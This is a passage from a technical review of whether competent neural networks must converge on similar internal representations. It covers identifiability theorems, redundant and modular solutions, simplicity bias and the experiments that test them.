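Nayebi's theorems about agents that bet on future events use a weaker standard of competence. An agent's regret is the proportion by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. Suppose that the average regret is $\delta$, and that in a share *q* of cases the chance of the event differs from one half by at least $\gamma$. Among those clear cases, the average probability of choosing the wrong side is at most

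$$\frac{\delta}{q}\cdot\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma}$$

For example, if average regret is 1 per cent, half the cases are clear and $\gamma=0.4$, the agent chooses the wrong side in at most 2.25 per cent of the clear cases. Its memory must therefore contain enough information for the agent to choose correctly in nearly all of them.

If the agent can observe the full state of its environment, suitable bets on how often an action leads from one state to another in *n* attempts reveal more. An outsider can use the agent's choices to reconstruct the transition probabilities. The average error is the sum of a term that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ and a term proportional to the agent's regret. If each bet covers only one attempt, the agent can perform well without an accurate model of the environment.

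When the agent sees only part of the state, its bets don't determine the probabilities, even if it bets perfectly. The best bet is the same whether an event has a 60 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance, and Nayebi constructs two environments in which every best bet is the same although the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities approximately, one can ask the agent to choose between the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeat this with *K* evenly spaced chances. The mean squared error of the reconstructed probabilities is then at most $2\delta+1/(4K^2)$, where $\delta$ is now the average regret on these choices. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points. Such tasks require the numerical probabilities that Vafidis and colleagues assume from the start.

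Nayebi's Corollary 5, the convergence result for two agents with minimal memories, again uses plain bets. On each test, the verdict for a history is a confident "yes" if the chance is at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$, a confident "no" if it is at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$, and neither if it is in between. A memory is minimal if histories with the same list of verdicts lead to the same memory state. The result also requires that whenever two histories have different lists, at least one test gives them opposite confident verdicts. As regret approaches zero, both memories then sort the histories into the same groups, so an invertible map connects them. The result covers only histories that occur in the evaluation.

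These premises are hard to satisfy together. Two histories with chances of 55 and 45 per cent may have the same list of verdicts, so a minimal memory merges them even though the best bet differs between them. Regret can approach zero only if such cases are very rare.

Two memories related by an invertible map may also be alike only in a weak sense. Suppose two agents need to distinguish only north-eastern, north-western, south-eastern and south-western cities. One agent stores the four groups at the corners of a square, as on a map, so a linear readout can separate north from south. The other stores them at four points on a line, in the order north-east, south-west, north-west, south-east. No single cut of that line separates north from south, and the north-eastern cities are closest to the south-western ones. Yet a table of four entries is enough to translate either memory into the other.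 Nayebi's theorem cannot exclude such arrangements because it does not restrict how the agent computes its bets from its memory.

### Identical probabilities over many answers

A stronger likeness follows when the readout is linear and the outputs match exactly. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models that assign a vector $g(y)$ to each possible answer *y* and compute its probability as

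$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

where $f(x)$ is the representation of the input at the last layer before the output. Many image classifiers and language models have this form. For a language model, *x* is the text so far and the answers are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

If two such models give the same probabilities, they also give the same ratio between the probabilities of any two answers *a* and *b*. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

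$$(g_1(a)-g_1(b))\cdot f_1(x)=(g_2(a)-g_2(b))\cdot f_2(x)$$

Each pair of answers thus gives one linear equation between the two representations. If the representations have *M* dimensions, *M* independent equations determine one from the other through an invertible linear map. The diversity condition is that *M* of these difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, which requires at least *M* + 1 answers. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, far more than the minimum of 769 answers.

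Here the number of answers must exceed the number of dimensions in the model, whereas Vafidis and colleagues compare the number of tasks with the number of latent variables in the world. Two yes-or-no tasks can force a 64-unit network to store a city's position but leave most of the network's dimensions unconstrained. The diversity condition ensures that the answers depend on every dimension of the last layer. Two perfect predictors of the same data give identical probabilities, so with enough varied answers their last layers must be linearly equivalent.

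Roeder and colleagues also looked for this pattern in imperfect models. They trained pairs of small networks to predict which part of an image belonged with another part. Each pair's representations became closer to linearly equivalent with more training data and with more hidden units, from 64 up to 8,192. The researchers also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found the last layers much more alike than three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which does not apply to earlier layers. However, the theorem does not strictly cover these last layers either, because the four models differ in width and do not give identical probabilities.

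### Nearly identical probabilities

Real models' outputs never match exactly, and a near match guarantees much less about their representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between two models' outputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between their log probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It proves that this gap can be arbitrarily small while the representations remain far from linearly equivalent.

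Their construction starts with a classifier in which each class has its own vector and each input's representation is closest in direction to the vector of its class. A second classifier uses the same vectors but assigns them to different classes. Lengthening all the class vectors makes both models more certain of the same answers and shrinks the divergence towards zero, without changing the representations of the inputs. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which measures linear similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, never rose above 0.001.

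The proof for exact matches depends on the ratios between all the probabilities, including those of very unlikely answers. Given a photograph of a truck, one model may assign the second-highest probability to "ship" and another to "horse". If both assign "truck" a probability close to 1, this difference hardly affects the divergence or the training loss. Nielsen and colleagues prove that when each input has a single correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss with representations that are not close to linearly equivalent. An error below a small threshold, which is how the solution set defines competence, therefore does not guarantee linear equivalence.

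Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers trained on ten classes of photographs, with representations of only two dimensions. Two training runs reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. One network placed the trucks between the cars and the ships, and the other placed them between the cars and the horses. The divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their probabilities differed substantially even though they performed equally well. The order of the classes is unusually important in two dimensions. In nine dimensions, ten class vectors can all be equally far apart, and reordering them is then only a rotation or reflection. They prove that dissimilar solutions exist in that case too, but use a different construction.

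A stricter measure of closeness restores the guarantee. It compares rescaled log-probabilities, so disagreements about unlikely answers count fully. If two models with *M*-dimensional representations are within $\varepsilon$ of each other by this measure, and some further conditions hold, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. That threshold is 0.25 for the two-dimensional image classifiers, whose measured distance was about 1.55. For a model with 768-dimensional representations, the threshold would be about 0.00065.

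In practice, similarity may not depend on such a strict match. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks of different widths on artificial classification tasks, with twenty seeds for each width, and kept those with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Wider networks were more similar to each other in both their outputs and their representations. The tasks were the same at every width, so the added similarity came from the networks' size and how they trained.

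### Why learning favours a shared representation

None of these theorems explains why a learner would find a shared representation. Baxter (1994), in *Learning Internal Representations*, gave an early explanation based on the amount of data. A representation that output "yes" for every handwritten 1 and "no" for everything else would make learning to recognize a 1 trivial, but it would be useless for other characters. A single task therefore does not contain enough information to identify a good representation for a family of tasks.

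*Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 1998) gives the saving for *n* tasks that share *k* features, computed by a network with *W* weights. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples that suffices for each task grows in proportion to

$$k+\frac{W}{n}$$

Each task needs enough examples to fit its own readout, but the examples needed to learn the features are divided among the tasks. With 10 features and 10,000 weights, the expression falls from 10,010 for one task to 110 for a hundred tasks. This is an upper limit on the examples needed per task, and it assumes that a small set of features suits all the tasks. To guarantee that the learned features also work for new tasks, the theorem requires a number of tasks proportional to *W*, which is usually far larger than the number of latent variables. The argument gives learners a reason to share features between tasks, but two learners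 could still learn different features that work equally well.

| Result | Main assumptions | Likeness obtained | What is left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vafidis and colleagues | Noisy inputs; correct probabilities on at least as many tasks as latent variables; boundaries that span them; one state for all tasks | Both representations contain the same estimate of the latent variables, in roughly linear form | Anything else the representations contain; the scale and angles of the latent directions |
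| Nayebi, Corollary 5 | Regret near zero on the same bets; minimal memories; tests that expose every relevant difference | An invertible map between memory states | All geometry; histories outside the evaluation |
| Roeder and colleagues | Identical probabilities; more answers than dimensions, with sufficiently varied vectors | Linear equivalence of the last layers | The choice of linear map; earlier layers |
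| Nielsen and colleagues, small divergence | Nearly equal probabilities | None guaranteed | The arrangement of the classes |
| Nielsen and colleagues, stricter distance | Nearly equal rescaled log-probabilities, including those of unlikely answers | Approximate linear equivalence | The choice of linear map; earlier layers |
| Baxter | Tasks that share a small set of features | None; the result concerns the number of examples | Which suitable features a learner finds |

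## Redundant solutions: the same answers from different inner geometry

A task tests only a model's answers, and different internal arrangements can produce the same answers. If these redundant solutions differ widely, models can be competent at any number of tasks and still represent the world differently. Even under the theorem about identical probabilities, two models' representations can differ by a linear map, which can change the geometry a great deal.

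Suppose that one network stores two independent variables of unit variance as $(z_1, z_2)$ and another stores them as $(z_1, 10z_2)$. Like the city map with one coordinate stretched tenfold, the second representation supports the same linear tasks as the first, but the linear CKA between the two is only

$$\frac{1+10^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1+10^4}}\approx 0.71$$

Even a cap on the size of the readout's weights would not exclude the stretched representation, because it needs smaller weights.

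A third network that stores $(10z_1, z_2)$ also supports the same tasks, but its CKA with the second is only 0.02. The low score reflects a real difference in geometry, since two inputs that differ only in $z_2$ are far apart in the second network and close in the third. More variables allow more such differences. With 100 independent variables, stretching one of them tenfold lowers the CKA with the original from 1 to about 0.20.

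### A hidden layer in the shape of an elephant

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the full range of redundant solutions for a simple network. It has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, so it turns an input *x* into hidden activations $W_1x$ and then into the output $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix *Q*,

$$W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x$$

The hidden activations change from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$, but the readout compensates, so the output stays the same. In the example above, $Q$ multiplies the second coordinate by ten. If $Q$ only rotates or reflects the activations, it preserves their similarity matrix, which contains the dot product of the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs. Other choices of $Q$ generally change this matrix.

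The network has further freedom when the inputs contain information the task does not require. The hidden layer can encode this information too, as long as the readout cancels its effect on the output.

Braun and colleagues studied a network that receives an arbitrary code for an item and must output the item's position in a hierarchy of categories. They found weights that arrange the items' hidden vectors in the outline of an elephant. The network still solves the task perfectly, but the similarity matrix of those vectors does not reflect the hierarchy.

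They divide the perfect solutions into four overlapping classes by what else the weights minimize. *X* is the matrix of training inputs, and the double bars again stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries.

| Class of solution | What it minimizes besides the training error | Similarity matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$, the size of the overall map from input to output | Almost arbitrary |
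| Minimum representation norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$, the size of the hidden activations plus that of the readout weights | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$, the size of all the weights | Unique |

The two minimum-norm requirements restrict *Q*, but the least-squares requirement does not, because it concerns only the product $W_2W_1$, which *Q* leaves unchanged. If the task is to output $z_1$ and $z_2$ from inputs that contain them directly, storing $(z_1,z_2)$ takes weights whose squares add up to 4. Storing $(z_1,10z_2)$ raises the total to about 102, because the second variable then needs an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1.

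The two minimum-norm classes generally have different similarity matrices, even for the same task. In the hierarchy task, minimizing the representation norm gave a matrix that followed the hierarchy, while minimizing the weight norm gave one that mixed the hierarchy with accidental similarities between the input codes. The two matrices are the same if the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

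### Generalization and noise

A natural response is that good models must also do well on new data and cope with noise, and that these demands might exclude the elephant. Braun and colleagues prove that two such demands do not. The error on a second set of data depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, so the solutions that generalize best still include ones with almost arbitrary hidden geometry. Random noise in the inputs, with variance $\sigma^2$, adds an expected error of

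$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$$

which again depends only on the product. Robustness to input noise therefore selects the least-squares solutions, elephants included.

Noise in the weights is different because it acts on the two layers separately. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error grows with $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$, so only the solutions with minimum representation norm are optimal. The example shows why, since an error in a unit's outgoing weight has ten times the effect when the unit stores $10z_2$ instead of $z_2$. If equally large random errors disturb the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, the squared error is about 50 times what it would be with $z_2$.

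Simulations with a nonlinear network gave similar results. The researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits. The units were ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images, displayed together, resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image.

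In a separate experiment, the researchers took networks trained from eight random starting points and rescaled units, duplicated units or added units that had no effect on the output. None of these changes raised the test error when there was almost no noise. When they added noise to the weights, the altered networks deteriorated faster than the originals, although duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

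These results show which solutions exist and which are robust, but not how often training finds each one. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one linear network's hidden activations from another's, the score depended mainly on the classes of the two solutions and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether two networks do the same thing.

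### More units, more freedom

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extend the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They study a broad set of ways to change the weights without changing the output for any input. All of these changes affect the hidden layer by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or by reversing these operations. A feature here is one unit's pattern of activity across inputs.

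Duplicating a unit can have the same effect on similarity as rescaling its activation. For example, a network can hold 100 copies of the unit that stores $z_2$ and divide the outgoing weight among them. This changes the similarity matrix exactly as multiplying the original unit's activation by ten would.

For ReLU networks, the similarity matrix is a sum of two parts:

$$H^{\mathsf T}H=\sum_{\ell}\gamma_\ell f_\ell f_\ell^{\mathsf T}+\sum_k\gamma'_k u_k u_k^{\mathsf T}$$

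The columns of *H* are the hidden vectors of the inputs. The function depends on the features $f_\ell$, which belong to the essential part. The features $u_k$ are auxiliary, because their effects on the output cancel or can be shifted elsewhere. The weights $\gamma_\ell$ and $\gamma'_k$ can take any positive values without changing the function. Yamins and Nayebi, whose theorems concern minimal networks, class the auxiliary part as redundant.

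Wider networks have room for more auxiliary features, so adding units widens the range of similarity scores compatible with a single function, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. If there are few test inputs compared with the number of input dimensions, as is common with images, a network's similarity matrix can correlate almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any reference matrix. For 100 such images, 4,949 units beyond the minimum are enough to make this possible. Theiss and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need not narrow the range of implementations if networks grow with the tasks, unless something else constrains how the networks implement them.

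Minimizing the weight norm can again remove this freedom. Under certain conditions, the auxiliary part disappears, and each essential feature is weighted in the similarity matrix in proportion to its contribution to the output. The geometry is then the same at every sufficiently large width.

This fixes the geometry for one function, but different functions can solve the same task. Theiss and colleagues show this with XOR, which requires answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent found six different ReLU networks with two hidden units each. They fall into two families that agree on the four XOR inputs but compute different functions between those points. The similarity matrices of the two families are almost uncorrelated, even though all six networks meet the conditions under which minimum weight norm gives each function a unique geometry.

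### Working solutions that ordinary training misses

If separately trained networks are alike, the task may have only one solution, or training may keep finding the same one among many. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) devised a method to distinguish these cases, called Iterative Neural Similarity Deflation. It trains one network normally, then trains others on the same task one at a time, adding a penalty for resembling any of the earlier networks.

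The penalty measures how well a linear map can predict the old network's activity from the new one's. It ignores the activity that directly determines the output, since both networks need that to solve the task. If it instead measured how well the old network's activity predicts the new one's, the new network could avoid the penalty simply by copying the old solution and adding a large amount of irrelevant activity.

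They tested the method on three tasks common in neuroscience:

- In context-dependent integration, a network receives two noisy streams of numbers and must keep a running total of whichever one a cue indicates.
- In the flip-flop task, it must remember whether the last pulse on each of three channels was positive or negative.
- In MemoryPro, it must remember an angle through a delay and then report it.

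For each task, they also trained 40 ordinary networks, ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. Within each task, all 40 reached essentially the same solution. For the flip-flop task, that solution was a set of eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube, one for each combination of remembered signs.

The penalized networks solved the tasks with oscillating activity instead. In the integration task, the shape of the activity's path over time indicated which stream was relevant, while in ordinary networks the activity's location indicated this. A linear readout could accurately identify the relevant stream in ordinary networks, but the first penalized network required a nonlinear readout. In MemoryPro, the direction that encoded the angle rotated during the delay.

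The penalized networks show that each task has more than one solution. Without that evidence, forty out of forty matching networks would have suggested that each has only one. The tasks alone therefore did not require the networks to be alike, and at least some of the similarity came from how they were trained.

Whether the alternatives count as equally competent depends on how competence is measured. Ordinary networks usually did better under the conditions used in training, and the penalized flip-flop networks had slight but visible flaws in their output, so a strict enough error limit would exclude some of the alternatives. But one penalized network did better than the ordinary ones at integration when the inputs were very noisy, and another did better at MemoryPro when both the noise and the memory demands were high.

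Ordinary training does not always lead to a single solution. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 400 networks on each of three tasks that involved comparing pulses or reproducing time intervals. The networks for each task fell into a few types. To store the size of a pulse, for instance, some settled into nearly steady states and others into repeating cycles. Networks with the same training settings and similar performance could respond very differently to delays or pulses outside the training range.

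All these experiments used one task at a time, so they do not test whether adding tasks would eliminate the alternatives. Qian and Pehlevan propose that test as future work.

### Simplicity as the missing constraint

Huh and colleagues concede that the tasks leave this freedom. To remove it, they rely on their simplicity bias hypothesis, that deep networks favour simple solutions. Part of the bias may come from deliberate measures such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, but they argue that the bias exists even without them.

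The hypothesis could refer to a preference for simple functions or for simple ways of computing them. A preference for simple functions might choose between the two XOR families, but it cannot choose between $(z_1,z_2)$ and $(z_1,10z_2)$, or exclude the elephant, because the redundant solutions in the last two cases compute the same function. The preference has to concern the implementation, such as the size of the weights, the amount of activity or the sensitivity to noise. In the Anna Karenina argument, this preference then excludes representations that the tasks allow.

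*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows how effective such a preference can be in linear networks of any depth, placed between fixed invertible maps that stand for the rest of a larger model. Almost all weights that minimize the error give two such networks different geometries, but stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights in finite steps using small random batches of data, favours the exceptions. In the paper's idealized version of this training, every layer of one network matches every layer of the other up to rotation and overall scale. This holds even if the networks differ in width and depth and receive their inputs in different formats, as long as an invertible linear map connects the formats.

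The alignment arises because finite, noisy training steps act like an extra penalty on large gradients. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) derive this penalty and show that it removes nearly all the continuous freedom in the weights, except for rotations. The alignment requires neither many tasks nor a preference for simple functions. Ziyin and Chuang therefore conclude that the alignment in their model comes from none of the three mechanisms proposed by Huh and colleagues.

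However, the result is fragile. With infinitely small steps and no noise, the geometry depends on the starting weights. Applying different invertible maps to the two networks' target outputs also breaks the match, and so does weight decay. Minimizing the weight norm did give a unique similarity matrix in the two-layer case, but only for a given set of inputs and outputs.

Suppose two networks must output $z_1$ and $z_2$, but one receives $z_2$ already multiplied by ten. The weights with the smallest norm make the first network store $(z_1,z_2)$ and the second store $(z_1,\sqrt{10}\,z_2)$, which gives a CKA of about 0.77. Minimizing the representation norm would make both store $(z_1,z_2)$, because that penalty does not include the incoming weights. Weight decay can therefore make networks with the same input format alike but still leave differences between networks with different formats.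 This matters for comparisons between vision and language models, whose inputs differ in much more than scale.

Others doubt that training produces economical representations at all. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that standard training tends to split a single concept into several pieces, which the network uses in different contexts even though one representation would have been enough.

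### Different costs select different memories

The appeal to simplicity works best if different optimization criteria all favour the same solution. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) examines this for one of the simplest possible memory tasks. A linear recurrent network with *N* units receives a number as a brief pulse and must output it after a delay $\tau$. The paper compares the solutions that minimize the weights, minimize the total activity, or limit the effect of noise.

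The solution with the smallest weights stores the number in a single direction of activity that persists through the delay. Gradient descent from small starting weights finds a solution of this kind. Such a solution uses more activity than necessary, because the network stays active throughout the delay and for some time afterwards.

To minimize activity, the network should stay almost inactive until the output is due. A long chain of units can do this by passing along a weak signal and amplifying it on the way, so that it reaches full strength at the right moment. Activity cannot fall below $\tau/N$, and a chain comes within a constant factor of this limit but needs many large weights. A network based on oscillations also comes within a constant factor, so different designs can be near-optimal.

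Robustness conflicts with low activity. If $E_x$ is the total activity for an input of size one, and $E_q$ measures how strongly noise in the units affects the output, then

$$E_xE_q\ge\tau^2$$

A network at this limit can halve its activity only by doubling its sensitivity to noise. By contrast, in the feedforward networks that Braun and colleagues studied, keeping activations and readout weights small was what made a solution robust. The comparison is inexact because their result concerned noise in the weights rather than in the activity, but it shows that efficiency and robustness do not always favour the same geometry.

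The pattern persisted in nonlinear networks that had to remember one of two stimuli. When weights were heavily penalized, the networks kept the memory in two stable states. As the penalty on activity grew relative to the penalty on weights, these states disappeared, and the networks relied on a precisely timed burst of activity instead.

Qian and Pehlevan then trained networks to reproduce one summary signal from the motor cortex of mice, which had to remember during a delay whether to respond left or right. Networks with an intermediate balance between the two penalties predicted the rest of the signal better than those at either extreme. As the penalty on activity increased, directions that accounted for little of the activity gained a large influence on the choice. Such directions contribute little to CKA, so two networks could score high even if they differ in activity that strongly influences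 their decisions.

Constraints can thus narrow the choice of inner geometry where tasks cannot. But for models to converge, they must share the constraints, in roughly the same balance, as well as the tasks. Two language models trained with similar methods may well meet this condition. It is harder to assume for a brain that has to save energy and an artificial network trained with a penalty on its weights.

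## Modular solutions: separate machinery for each task

Every readout in the intersection argument works from the same representation, but different readouts can use different parts of it. A network could answer questions about time zones with one group of units and questions about distances with another. A new task would then need a new group of units and leave the old ones unchanged. If competent models are modular in this way, adding tasks need not change how they represent anything they could already handle.

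### Placing solutions side by side

For each of *N* tasks, choose any competent representation $r_i$ and a readout $f_i$ that solves the task from it. Joining the representations end to end gives a larger one:

$$r(x)=(r_1(x),r_2(x),\dots,r_N(x))$$

The readout for task *i* applies $f_i$ to block *i* and ignores the other blocks, so *r* is competent for all *N* tasks. If each of five tasks has three solutions, there are $3^5=243$ such combinations, and a sixth task with three solutions raises the number to 729.

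This growth does not contradict the rule that an extra task can never enlarge the solution set, because the networks also get larger as tasks are added. A fixed network with five blocks, each with ten possible arrangements, has 100,000 possible representations. If three arrangements of each block are competent for that block's task, 30,000 representations solve the first task and only 243 solve all five. The solution set shrinks, but all three solutions to the first task remain available. If training picks at random among the three solutions to each task, two networks use the same solution for a third of their tasks on average, however many tasks there are.

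The construction multiplies existing differences between solutions. If each task had only one solution, there would be only one combination, since $1^5=1$. In the earlier example with the sums $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, a network with a separate unit for each sum is modular, but it is linearly equivalent to a network that stores latitude, longitude and elevation. The theorem of Vafidis and colleagues also covers modular networks, and under its conditions the separate parts must together contain an estimate of every latent variable. Modularity therefore weakens the case for similar geometry more than the case for shared information.

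It does add one new kind of freedom, which is the choice of tasks that share a part. Five tasks can form groups in 52 ways, from a single group to five separate ones. Suppose that four tasks depend on latitude and four on longitude. One network stores a separate copy of latitude for each latitude task and a single shared copy of longitude, and another does the reverse. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the linear CKA between the networks is

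$$\frac{4\cdot1+1\cdot4}{4^2+1^2}=\frac{8}{17}\approx0.47$$

although both contain the same information in linearly readable form.

### Limited capacity

One reply is that a model eventually runs out of room for separate machinery. If it has 512 dimensions and each task uses 16, it can keep only 32 tasks separate, so a 33rd forces some sharing. But the pressure to share is weak at first, because if just two of the 33 tasks share their dimensions, the rest fit. It also disappears if the model grows with the number of tasks, since a network with 1,024 dimensions has room for 64.

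Superposition loosens the limit further by storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not exactly perpendicular. A standard bound for random directions shows that a 512-dimensional space has room for nearly 3,000 directions if the cosine of the angle between any two can be as large as 0.25 in absolute value. At 16 directions per task, that is enough for 186 tasks, compared with 32 if all the directions had to be perpendicular.

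The features interfere with each other, so reading one also picks up a little of every other active feature. Two random directions in this 512-dimensional space have a typical cosine of about 0.044. If only the 16 features of one task are active, and they vary independently and equally strongly, the interference is about 17 per cent of the signal. If the features of all 186 tasks are active at once, it is about 2.4 times as strong as the signal. No linear readout can remove the interference in that case, because at most 512 independent variables can be read exactly from 512 dimensions.

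Superposition therefore helps keep tasks separate when a model works on only a few of them at a time. A language model answering one question may work this way, but a network that has to answer every question about each input does not.

An experiment with recurrent networks suggests that limited capacity is not the main reason networks share machinery between tasks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on two tasks that involved remembering an angle, and the networks used the same machinery for both. To test whether limited capacity was the cause, the researchers trained networks nearly ten times larger and removed the noise. To their surprise, these networks shared machinery too. The result removes one reason to expect modular solutions, and something other than limited capacity must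 explain why they did not appear.

### Economy and data

Sharing can be cheaper even when there is plenty of room. Suppose that four tasks all require the latitude as their answer, and that a linear network has one hidden layer. With a separate hidden unit for each task, the network needs four incoming and four outgoing weights of 1, whose squares add up to 8. With one shared unit, an incoming weight of $\sqrt2$ and four outgoing weights of $1/\sqrt2$ are enough, and the squares add up to 4. For *N* such tasks, the totals are

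$$2N\ \text{(separate)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\sqrt N\ \text{(shared)}$$

For a hundred tasks, the total is 200 in the first case and 20 in the second. If each task instead requires its own independent latent variable, sharing does not reduce the total.

Weight decay would thus favour sharing where tasks depend on the same latent variables, which is the case that matters for the Anna Karenina argument. But this pressure exists only if training includes such a penalty. Driscoll and colleagues' standard training penalized both large weights and high activity, so these penalties may have contributed to the sharing they found. They suspect, however, that the sharing came mainly from the structure of the tasks, which were built from common subtasks, and possibly from the dynamics of gradient descent.

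Sharing also reduces the amount of data needed, as Baxter's theory predicts. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found a related benefit in feedforward networks. Training on several tasks produced abstract representations, which store each variable along its own direction regardless of the other variables' values. These representations allowed the networks to learn new tasks from few examples.

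Driscoll and colleagues tested reuse more directly. They trained networks on some tasks, froze them, and adjusted only the input vector that signals a new task. The new task was to remember an angle and then respond in the opposite direction. Networks trained on just two tasks, one involving memory and the other an opposite response, learned it about as quickly and as well as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to respond in the opposite direction were much slower or failed.

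Neither saving determines which features a model's tasks share. The reply based on data is also weaker when each task has plenty of its own examples, because separate modules can then learn just as accurately.

### When trained networks share and when they separate

Driscoll and colleagues built on an earlier experiment in which a recurrent network with 256 units learned 20 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to monkeys, involving memory, decisions, categories and the suppression of an automatic response. The units formed about 15 clusters, each active mainly in a subset of the tasks. Most clusters served a process shared by several tasks, so the network was modular by process rather than by task. But when the experimenters varied the training settings, successful networks had from 2 to 30 clusters, and the number depended mostly on the activation function, the rule that converts a unit's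 input into its activation.

Driscoll and colleagues found an explanation for this variation. For each of 48 combinations of settings, they trained three networks on 15 tasks. When activations could not be negative, the networks assigned different computations to different units. When activations could be positive or negative, similar clusters lay along directions that combined many units, so counting specialized units would have missed them. This difference does not affect CKA or linear equivalence, because a rotation can turn one arrangement into the other.

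Their main finding concerns what they call dynamical motifs, patterns of activity that carry out a particular computation. To remember an angle, for example, a network can use a ring of stable states, one for each angle. The researchers gradually changed the instruction from one task to another and tracked the stable states. If the states moved smoothly, they counted the motif as shared.

Tasks that required memory of an angle shared a ring, and two tasks that required memory of a category shared a pair of stable states. But a task that required responding immediately towards a stimulus and one that required responding away from it after a delay showed no sign of a shared motif while the stimulus was present. This negative result is less certain, because a different path between the two instructions might have revealed a smooth transition. Switching off a cluster of units usually harmed only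 the tasks that used its motif.

The networks also grouped tasks in similar ways. The pattern of similarity between tasks was more alike across trained networks than between trained and untrained ones, and mostly the same tasks had their own motifs under different settings. This is evidence against the form of modularity most damaging to the Anna Karenina argument, in which each network divides its tasks differently. It does not show that the shared parts have the same geometry across networks.

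Other studies also found that sharing depends on what the tasks require. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* examined 20 networks, each trained on five choice tasks. Four tasks used largely overlapping directions of activity. The fifth, which required memory because it presented its options one after another, used directions nearly perpendicular to the rest. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) studied monkeys that switched between three related tasks and found that the same subspaces of brain activity carried the relevant information in several tasks.

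Modularity also depends on the form of the input. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, studied networks whose correct response to a stimulus depended on the context. Specialized groups of units emerged only when the input was low-dimensional, even without any constraint on the wiring. This may be because a high-dimensional input already combines stimulus and context in many ways, so a simple readout can find the right answer without dedicated units. If so, two networks performing the same tasks could differ in modularity because their inputs differ in form.

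Tasks may also fail to shape the representation at all. *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks* (Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) distinguishes "lazy" networks, which learn mainly by adjusting their readouts, from "rich" ones, which change their representations. A large lazy network can keep its random starting features and add a new readout for each task. Although it has no modules, it can learn a new task without altering its representation of the old ones, as a modular network can.

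At the other extreme, Farrell and colleagues describe "exclusive" representations, which discard whatever the task does not require. A network trained only to sort cities by hemisphere might keep the sign of the latitude and discard the rest. This removes irrelevant differences between networks, but a later task that needs the discarded information becomes harder to learn and may require new machinery. Whether a network becomes exclusive depends on its starting weights, training objective and optimizer. In one classification task, this compression vanished when researchers replaced the optimizer RMSprop with plain stochastic gradient descent.

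### Fractured and entangled representations

Evidence that training finds shared machinery comes mostly from small networks trained on tasks built from a few common parts. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley argue that ordinary training often fails to find such machinery. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that networks split single concepts into pieces and mix up things that should be independent. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which handles each regularity once and keeps independent factors apart. Clean modules would avoid the mixing but could still be fractured if several contained their own versions of the same concept.

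The comparison uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network produces each picture by converting each pixel's coordinates into a colour. The finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input, and each hidden unit's activity can also be shown as a picture.

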